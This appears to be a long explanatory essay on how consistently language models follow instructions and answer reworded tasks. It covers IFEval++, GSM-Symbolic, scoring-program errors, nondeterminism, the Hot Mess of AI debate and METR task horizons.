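In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions whose requirements a short program can check. There are 25 types of requirement, such as writing at least 400 words, replying entirely in capitals or avoiding commas. Dong and colleagues used a language model to write nine near-equivalents of each instruction, and named the enlarged benchmark IFEval++.

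They altered the instructions in three ways and wrote three variants of each kind. One of the original instructions is to write a blog post of at least 400 words about how to sleep well.

- A reworded variant asks for a "blog-style article" on the same subject, with the same minimum length.
- A variant with an added request also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the length.
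- A variant with a changed requirement asks for around 450 words. If a requirement has nothing to adjust, as with a reply in JSON, the variant sets a different task that calls for the same format.

The main score, reliable@10, requires a model to pass the original and all nine variants. Dong and colleagues had each model pick the most probable next word at every step, so run-to-run variation should have little effect on the results.

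A language model can write faulty variants, for example by combining two requirements that no answer could both meet. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini compare each variant with the program that would score it. In one trial, this check caught 2,997 of 3,000 planted faults, though natural faults may be harder to spot. Some of the original instructions were also faulty. One required the letter "o" at least six times, while the scoring program allowed only fewer than six. Dong and colleagues corrected the faults they knew of before testing any models.

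An earlier, smaller experiment tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 48 instructions about length. Each instruction appeared in versions asking for "at least", "at most" or "around" a certain number of words, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, which gave 10,944 prompts. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" was enough to make the model fail many of the instructions. The new limit was no harder to meet, because any answer that keeps to 600 words also keeps to 610. The larger Qwen3-32B was unstable in the same way.

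### Results for 46 models

GPT-5 did best of the 46 models. It passed 95.9% of the 541 original instructions, but it passed all ten versions of only 78.4%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better, since a developer's later models usually did better than its earlier ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.0% on reliable@10, against 57.1% for Llama-3.1-70B.

The weakest models lost the most. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, and an old version of GPT-3.5 fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. Much of that drop comes from how the score is calculated, because a model that often fails is likely to fail at least once in ten tries. Like pass^k, reliable@k measures capability and consistency together.

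Reliable@10, the share of instructions a model handles in every version, still ranks models differently from accuracy. Google's Gemma-3-IT-27B was 17th of the 26 open models in accuracy on the original instructions, with 84.3%, but 7th on reliable@10, with 61.6%. One of the two open models tied for second on accuracy, with 91.3%, scored 63.2% on reliable@10. A buyer who compared only accuracy would see a gap of 7 points between these two models, but the gap on reliable@10 is less than 2 points.

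The three kinds of alteration had different effects. The middle columns of the table below show how often a model passed both the original task and all three variants of one kind.

| | Original only | With rewordings | With added requests | With changed requirements | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |

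Rewording lowered performance the least, and it is the alteration that most clearly leaves the task unchanged. (In the Princeton tests, which also reworded instructions, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy.) Dong and colleagues suspect that the other two alterations make the task harder. This is plainly true in the sleep example, where a response can miss "around 450" words by being too long or too short, while "at least 400 words" rules out only short responses. Part of GPT-5's fall to 78.4% therefore reflects harder tasks rather than inconsistency on comparable ones. The 5.5-point drop from rewording alone is a safer measure of that inconsistency.

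Varying the instructions also lowered scores more than repeating them did. Dong and colleagues ran the original instructions ten times on four models at temperature 1 and calculated pass^10.

| | Accuracy | pass^10 (same instruction ten times) | reliable@10 (ten versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
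| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Llama-3.3-70B's score fell 6.5 points when the instructions were repeated and 21.1 points when they were varied. Harder variants also account for some of this difference. But a tester who only repeated the instructions would have expected the model to handle about 86% of them dependably, which is too optimistic for users who phrase their own instructions.

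Reliable@k also depends on k, the number of versions. When Dong and colleagues added more rewordings, the score kept falling until k was about 16. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini looked equally reliable with a few versions, but GPT-4.1-mini scored higher with many. Scores are comparable only when they use the same k and the same kinds of variant.

### Which failures cluster

If GPT-5 had an independent 4.1% chance of failing each prompt, it would pass all ten versions of about 66% of the instructions (0.959¹⁰). It actually passed all ten versions of 78.4%, so its failures must be partly systematic, with some instructions causing failures in many versions and others in none.

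This calculation assumes that the variants are as hard as the originals. If they are harder, independent failures would leave fewer than 66% of the instructions intact, and the clustering is stronger than the calculation suggests. Independent failures would produce the observed 78.4% only if the variants were easier, with an average pass rate of 97.6%.

Dong and colleagues also report results by type of requirement, and these avoid the assumption. For each type they give an average score and the share of instructions passed in all ten versions. The average evidently covers all ten versions, because GPT-5's average for replies in capitals is 80.4%, which equals 201 of 250 answers but does not correspond to a whole number of the 25 instructions. Together, the two percentages give the number of failed answers and the number of instructions they affected.

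| Requirement | Instructions | Answers that failed | Instructions with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply in capitals | 25 | 49 of 250 | 14 |
| Number of words | 50 | 20 of 500 | 6 |
| Reply in JSON | 17 | 19 of 170 | 8 |
| Certain words forbidden | 48 | 13 of 480 | 12 |
| Reply in a given language | 30 | 5 of 300 | 5 |

GPT-5 failed about a fifth of the time when told to reply in capitals. This is a systematic deficit, so anyone who knows about it can tell from the instruction alone that GPT-5 may fail. GPT-5 rarely failed length requirements overall, but its 20 failures came from only six instructions, so a few length instructions were much harder for it than the rest.

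By contrast, the thirteen failures with forbidden words were spread over twelve instructions, so eleven of those instructions had only one failure in ten versions. Someone who had seen GPT-5 handle the other nine versions would have had no warning of the failure. The five failures to reply in the right language were also on five different instructions. The numbers are small, and an instruction can contain several requirements, so some of these answers may have failed for another reason. Even so, the results for this model on this benchmark include both a describable weakness and failures that look erratic.

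Models also differ in which classes of requirement they handle poorly. GPT-4.1 met requirements about the frequency of a letter in all ten versions 30.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for GPT-5. All six models in this breakdown had difficulty replying in capitals, but Qwen3-32B passed all ten versions for 12% of these tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 60%. A company that has tested one model for weaknesses would have to repeat the tests before switching to another.

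### The irrelevant clause

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the Apple study behind the kiwi problem, is an older and the best-known test with altered tasks. It turned 100 school arithmetic questions into templates and generated 50 questions from each, with different names and numbers. The numbers stayed in a similar range so that the sums would not become harder. This gave 50 sets of 100 questions, and a solver that had mastered a template would get it right in every set.

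GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on 50 sets of 100 math problems, with the same problems in each set but different numbers, and the models' scores varied between sets. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15. Chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model is right 80% of the time and its failures are independent, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets will differ by about 18. The gaps therefore don't show that any set was harder than another, but they do show that a model could solve a problem with some numbers and fail it with others.

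Changing the numbers in a question affected accuracy more than changing the names. Most models also did better on the original questions, which come from a widely used public benchmark, than on the variants, though GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions were in the training data.

Adding an irrelevant clause, like the remark about the small kiwis, reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Accuracy stayed low even when the prompt included several worked examples of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training rather than reasoning.

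This result is now historical, and the choice of clauses may have exaggerated it from the start. A March 2026 rerun tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with added clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style, 945 of which were usable. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o had gone from 94.9% to 63.0%. GPT-5.5 then judged the added clause to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those, the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

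Many of the rejected clauses could reasonably change the answer. In one, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", and a careful reader might well subtract them from the total. The remark about small kiwis is borderline, because a person might wonder why the question mentions them and decide that they don't count.

The rerun isn't conclusive. It used a language model to screen out ambiguous clauses, which may have removed some that mislead language models but would not mislead a person. A second model used as auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two often disagreed, though the drops were within the range of chance with either. With only 117 questions, the rerun could also miss a real loss of a few points. But the large drops from 2024 are no longer good evidence about current models. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so better models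 can't be the only reason for the smaller drop.

### Failures of the scoring program

Judging by the rerun, much of the problem lies in the questions. The scoring program may also mark correct answers wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scoring errors explain most of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported.

The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. It scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability and ignores the model's written answer. For open questions, it extracts the answer by fixed rules. The alternative method gives another language model the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and asks whether the reply is right.

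On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the traditional score of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge made almost no difference.

Rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues compared the order of the models under every pair of templates, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical. For the same four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 with fixed rules to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the ranking still depended a good deal on the template. On the MATH benchmark, where the fixed rules recognize equivalent expressions, they were already about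 as stable as the judge, so the problem is crude scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found an even simpler fault. The study tested small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), under five prompts. One prompt asked the model to think step by step and give the letter of its answer on the last line, but the scoring program relied mostly on the first character of the reply. It usually marked replies that began with "The" or "Let" as wrong, whatever answer they reached.

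On ARC-Challenge, the average accuracy of five models appeared to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer", accuracy rose to 75.5%. When they instead added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and let the model produce one more letter, accuracy rose to 80.8%, slightly higher than with the other prompts.

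Measures of confidence have the same weakness. A model's confidence can be defined as the probability it gives its chosen answer, or as that probability divided by the total probability it gives all valid answers. For Mistral-7B on one sentiment classification prompt, the calibration error was 0.891 under the first definition and 0.066 under the second.

Faulty tests can affect results for newer models too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) originally reported that GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, correctly answered only 7 of 11 questions about rules with chains of exceptions. A later version withdraws the result. No saved program reproduced it, and a new run on the same questions, with every reply recorded, scored 11 out of 11. A fault in the test software most likely caused the lower score.

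These examples are a good reason to distrust any large drop until somebody has read the failed answers, but they don't explain every drop. A program can directly check the IFEval++ requirements, such as whether an answer has at most 610 words, so a judge that understood synonyms would make little difference. Karmakar and Chatterjee also found wide gaps between the four prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. On the sentiment test, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 for the larger Mistral-7B.

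Some of those gaps may also come from faulty scoring. The largest, 92 points, is for a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee limited its answers to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it probably often ran out of tokens before it reached a conclusion.

Even if a format mismatch is a mistake in the test, it can still matter in practice. If the retailer's payment software reads only the first word of the refund agent's reply, an agent that starts with "Looking at the order" will fail however good its decision is. The retailer can fix this once it knows about the problem, as Karmakar and Chatterjee did. Until then, a prompt edit that changes how the reply begins can break the agent.

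### Stable averages, changing answers

Hua and colleagues measured how stable average accuracy was. A customer with one request cares more about whether the answer to it would change if the task were slightly altered, and the researchers' data suggest that it often would.

To check the judge, people marked a sample of answers by hand. The sample covered 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, with one model's answers under all 12 templates, or 600 answers per benchmark. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice questions and GPT-4.1-mini for the open-ended ones. A question counts as stable if all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong.

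| Benchmark | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues regard 73% as high and conclude that the template has minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. But the result changed for more than a quarter of the questions, and for nearly half of those in GPQA Diamond, which matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the model. The 73% also includes questions the model got wrong every time, so the share it answered correctly under every template is smaller.

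Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how both descriptions can be true. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across the templates, yet its answers to 7 of the 50 hand-marked questions changed between right and wrong. On a 1,000-question test, the same share would be 140 questions. If the model had an independent 50% chance of answering each of these correctly under every template, the number it got right would have a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about 6, which is 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on the whole test. Accuracy would stay almost constant because the gains and losses would nearly cancel.

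Marking errors could make the models look less stable than they are. If the markers misjudged 1% of answers at random, about 11% of perfectly stable questions would show a change among their 12 answers. That could explain much of the instability on ARC-Challenge. To explain the GPQA Diamond result, the markers would have had to misjudge more than 5% of answers, which seems unlikely for multiple-choice questions, especially as Hua and colleagues report that the markers rarely disagreed. But GPQA Diamond is so hard that a small model like Gemma-2 may often be guessing, and guesses change easily. These percentages are all imprecise because each benchmark was tested with only 50 questions and one model.

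The same problem applies to a study that found changes in wording had little effect on models. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 simple logic questions about geometric figures and put them to 24 older models in four versions. One version stated that triangles have three sides, another replaced "triangle" with the invented word "marmal", and a third reversed the question so that yes became no. The best models were right about 70% of the time, and most were no better than a fixed baseline of 51%. Few of the differences between versions were statistically significant.

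Raganato and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. Like Princeton's robustness ratios, the test doesn't detect changes that cancel out, so a model that guessed on every question would usually show no significant difference between versions. The study therefore shows that none of the versions was much harder than the others for most models, but not that any model answered consistently.

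Some tasks are more sensitive to wording than others. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten new versions of each of 12,000 varied instructions, including requests for code, stories and calculations. Another model, Qwen-plus, carried out all 132,000 originals and new versions, and a third graded the results from 1 to 100. Grades varied less between versions of an instruction when their average was high. In a linear fit, the average grade accounts for 70% of the variation in the standard deviation.

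Part of this relationship is built into the measures, because a single very bad answer both lowers the average and raises the standard deviation. Some of the new versions also changed the task itself, by adding long irrelevant passages or making the request vague. But the pattern agrees with the IFEval++ results, in which a few kinds of instruction caused a large share of the problems. It suggests that deployers should be most alert to variation on tasks the system already does badly, but should not assume that a good average on a task rules variation out.

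### The software around the model

A model's performance can also change when the task stays the same but the software around the model changes. Dong and colleagues tested several system prompts, the standing instructions a company adds before the user's request. Some prompts that gave the model a persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. One persona clearly hurt Qwen3-8B but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. In tests by Raj and colleagues, moving a bug description from the prompt to an issue tracker hurt performance more than rewording it did. A company should therefore test the complete system it intends to use, and retest it after changing the software.

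## Why does a system pass one version of a task and fail the next, and does greater capability end it?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, the software picks one, and the text with that token added becomes the input for the next step. A difference in a single token therefore changes the input to every later step.

### Why identical requests get different answers

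At any temperature above zero, the software picks each token partly at random, favouring those with high scores. Suppose two runs of a refund agent are identical until one writes "The customer qualifies" and the other writes "The customer requests". The run that wrote "qualifies" will probably go on to justify a refund, even if checking the policy would have ruled it out.

At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same request should get the same answer every time. It often doesn't, because computers round numbers, and the order of a sum can change the result. A computer that keeps about 16 digits gets 0 from (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 from 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, which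 shifts the scores very slightly. The shift can change which token is chosen only when two are almost tied, but a long answer contains many near-ties.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same.

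Rabanser and colleagues attribute the run-to-run variation they found at temperature zero to causes of this kind. They could not set the temperature of the reasoning models they tested, so ordinary random sampling probably contributed to the variation in those models too.

### How a change of wording alters the calculation

A reworded request can get a different answer even when nothing in the process is random. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for the reason inside the calculation, using multiple-choice questions and 50 open models. They took the model's score for the correct answer (the logarithm of its odds), hid the words of the question in every possible combination, and recorded how the score changed. This shows how much a group of words contributes jointly, beyond what its parts contribute. Their example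 is "He is a green hand", where the last two words together mean a beginner:

joint effect = score with both words − score with "green" only − score with "hand" only + score with neither

If these scores were 3.0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, the joint effect would be 2.0. The effects of all the groups add up to exactly the model's score.

In one example, Qin and colleagues asked the model which of four animals does not lay eggs. It correctly chose dogs, but when they changed the word "Answers" in the template to "ANSWERS", it chose chickens. The change left the connection between laying and eggs intact, with the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" going from 0.62 to 0.61. But it removed the combination that made dogs the exception, as the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

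Across the models Qin and colleagues examined in detail, about half of the strong effects switched sign when the answer changed, and fewer than 7% stayed roughly the same. Most of the effects were unstable even when the answer did not change. Correct answers to two wordings may therefore come from rather different calculations, though the researchers did not establish that this hidden instability predicts failure on a third wording.

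Sensitivity was lower in larger models, models with additional training on example answers, models that use their whole network for every token, and models whose prompt included worked examples. All four factors mainly stabilized the effects of small groups of words, while the effects of large groups remained the most sensitive. Arithmetic may partly explain why large groups were more sensitive. The basic formula for a group of eight words combines 256 scores, half of them subtracted, so small, unrelated changes in the scores would produce a change about 16 times as large in the joint effect. The method is also better at describing sensitivity than at explaining how training produced it.

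### Common answers, rare answers and shortcuts

Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of Internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would therefore do better when the task, the input or the correct answer is common in such text, even where frequency should not matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

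One task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 are over 100 times more common online than shifts of 12, but a person who can decode one can decode the other. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

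| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy when common | Accuracy when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a shift cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected failures, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary work. But the differences between the columns suggest that a system's tendency to produce familiar text can override its instructions, and that the result reads well enough for the error to go unnoticed.

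Another example from McCoy and colleagues looks like a learned shortcut. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32 to get 622.4. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two calculations are equally hard, but the first is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which appears often on the Internet. A model can do well on that formula without having a dependable method for similar ones, so a tester who tried only the temperature conversion would overestimate the model's ability. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to how common each task is. They did not examine how the model computed either answer, so the shortcut remains an inference.

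Training for step-by-step reasoning weakened these effects without removing them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, but partly because the tasks had become too easy for it. When every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting depended on the later letters, o1 again did clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

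When forming acronyms, o1 was 100% accurate with the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate with the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. The second-letter version, which is rarer, was still harder for o1, but it succeeded by reasoning for longer.

For a deployer, these failures fall between systematic and erratic. They tend to occur when the correct answer is unusual, so the retailer could reasonably watch refunds under an odd clause of its policy more closely than routine ones. But many will still seem unpredictable, because nobody at the retailer can look up how often a phrase appeared in the training data.

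### How small errors build up

On a long task, even rare mistakes matter. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. This assumes that any mistake ruins the task and that mistakes are independent. Neither is quite true, because an agent may notice an error and correct it, and an early error may make later ones more likely.

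In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested how errors build up in a setting where they could measure everything. They generated 20,000 paths towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface and trained small networks, of the same type as language models, to predict each next step. During training, a network always received the correct current position. In the test, it had to predict 2,048 steps in a row, each from the position its previous prediction had reached, so each error became part of the next input.

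As the number of steps grew, the networks' end points scattered more relative to how far their average lay from the target. Larger networks came closer to the target, but the distance between their average and the target shrank faster than the scatter did. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. The networks always picked the most probable digit, so the scatter came from different starting points. This is a form of variation between versions of a task, since similar starts led to dissimilar ends. The largest network had only 5 million parameters, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism clearly but is weak evidence about commercial agents.

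### The same mistake or different mistakes

Statisticians split a system's average squared error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct refund is $40, and three agents each handle the request many times.

| Agent | Payments | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
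|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Always $46 | $46 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| D | $34 or $46, equally often | $40 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| E | $40 or $52, equally often | $46 | 36 | 36 | 72 | 0.5 |

The retailer can correct agent C by subtracting $6 from every payment. No such adjustment works for agent D, although its error is the same size.

Hägele and colleagues use the last column, which they call error-incoherence, as their main measure. For pass/fail results, it can rise as an agent improves. If an agent passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. If agent B fails at random on a tenth of its runs, its error-incoherence is 0.9. If it improves to one failure in a hundred runs, its error-incoherence rises to 0.99, although it makes a tenth as many mistakes. Agent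 A scores 0, and so would a version of B that always failed on the same refunds. Like a high pass^k, low error-incoherence doesn't show that anyone can describe the failures.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The main experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* measured this share in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included hard science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, real software repairs from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of worked examples before each question and drew three answers with each set, so the variance on those two benchmarks includes some sensitivity to the surrounding text as well as run-to-run variation.

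Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, or by how many actions the agents took on the software repairs. In every setting, when reasoning or action sequences were longer, variance made up a larger share of the error or the answers varied more. Models also reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question at that question's median reasoning length. Variance still made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same.

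This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but the way the questions are built could still affect the result. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* points out that a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of a question's options, while a long chain can support more. Wrong answers would then vary more after long reasoning, whichever model was answering.

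Hägele and colleagues also found that raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This too suggests that length itself does not cause incoherence. They suspect that a larger budget gives models more chance to backtrack and correct themselves. A model that reasons for unusually long within a given budget may simply be having trouble with the question.

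Agents tend to be less accurate on questions that they reason about at length, so a type of request that always leads to long reasoning deserves more checking. But among several runs of the same request, the longer ones were wrong about as often as the shorter ones, so a deployer should be careful about treating long reasoning as a sign that a particular run is wrong.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

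Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU and GPQA, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, variance also fell to a smaller share of the remaining error. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or grew because bias shrank faster than variance, though Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the hardest MMLU questions.

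In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the critic RobertM objects that the paper emphasizes the exceptions. He notes that for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five question groups on each benchmark, and rose only slightly in the hardest group. He also objects to calling the ratio "incoherence", because it can be close to 1 in a model that rarely errs, as it is for the improved agent B. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the relationship with size is complex, but that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more repeatable. He considers the result about length much more robust. Another reply for the team conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name.

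The two sides are closer on the data than the tone of their exchange suggests. RobertM accepts that the paper could honestly have reported a result about task length, and Sohl-Dickstein doesn't claim that larger models are generally less consistent. They disagree mainly about very advanced AI. Hägele and colleagues infer that its failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM argues that the experiments provide almost no evidence about that, and the team agreed that some of its writing had overstated the implications. Results from multiple-choice questions put to fairly small models do seem to be weak evidence for such a forecast.

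*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence combines failures with different causes and different fixes. That seems right. Rounding on a busy server, a changed example in the prompt and a wrong turn early in a long task could all raise error-incoherence, because each would count as variance, but an engineer would deal with each differently.

### Does higher accuracy bring consistency?

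The best-known reason to doubt that greater capability ends the problem is still an older study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams, graded by how hard people find them. The larger and more heavily trained models were more accurate overall, but they still failed on some easy items, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely stop checking. They also avoided fewer questions, often giving plausible wrong answers instead, which are harder to notice. Their answers were more stable under rewording, though pockets of instability remained at every level of difficulty.

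That study is dated, because its newest models predate models trained to reason at length. Reasoning has improved letter counting, once a notorious weakness of language models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on five counting questions, asking each model every question 100 times in each condition. The models were right in 80.3% of 3,000 answers without reasoning and 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. Two Claude models each got all 500 answers right in both conditions.

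This illustrates the optimists' strongest point, that very high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency. The point is partly arithmetic, since pass^10 is never below the average accuracy to the power of ten. At 80.3% accuracy, pass^10 could be as low as 11%, but at 99.3% it cannot be lower than about 94%. Reliability would therefore need no separate measurement if capability rose far enough.

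Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is correct only near perfect accuracy. They compare it to saying that a perfectly accurate classifier must also be perfectly fair, since any group with more errors would pull accuracy below 100%. That doesn't help anyone assess a classifier that makes mistakes. They add that a system can score high on a benchmark and still do much worse when the input changes slightly, because the score covers only the tasks and wordings that the tester used.

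The reply is convincing for agents at about 80% accuracy, like the most accurate one in the Princeton tests. It is weaker for narrow jobs. To guarantee a pass^10 of 95%, an agent needs an average accuracy of about 99.5%, and the letter-counting results suggest that accuracy on some simple tasks is already near that level. Such an agent might still fail when a request is slightly altered. Below that level, larger models may also be at a disadvantage. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that these models have more ways to solve a task, and so vary more from run to run.

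### Task horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and fitted a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

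Both horizons have risen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon had grown almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon had not quite doubled. Newer models have longer horizons still, but this pair shows how the gap between the two can widen even as both rise.

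Some gap is inevitable, because a longer task offers more opportunities to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of its size. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as measured in human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

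Here T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.32 × T₅₀, and setting it to 0.99 gives a 99% horizon of about T₅₀/69.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant failure rate | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

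Ord's model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well but is off by a factor of more than three for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate of 289 minutes is uncertain, with a margin of error from under two hours to more than twenty. At the bottom of that range, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes. But if the central estimates are right, Opus 4.5 failed on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies, and did better on very long ones.

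A likely explanation is that the failure rate differs between kinds of task. Suppose there are two kinds, equally common at every task length, and each follows Ord's model exactly. The agent's success rate halves with every 30 minutes of work on one kind and every 20 hours on the other. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is then just under two hours and its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes, rather than the 38 minutes that Ord's model would predict from that 50% horizon.

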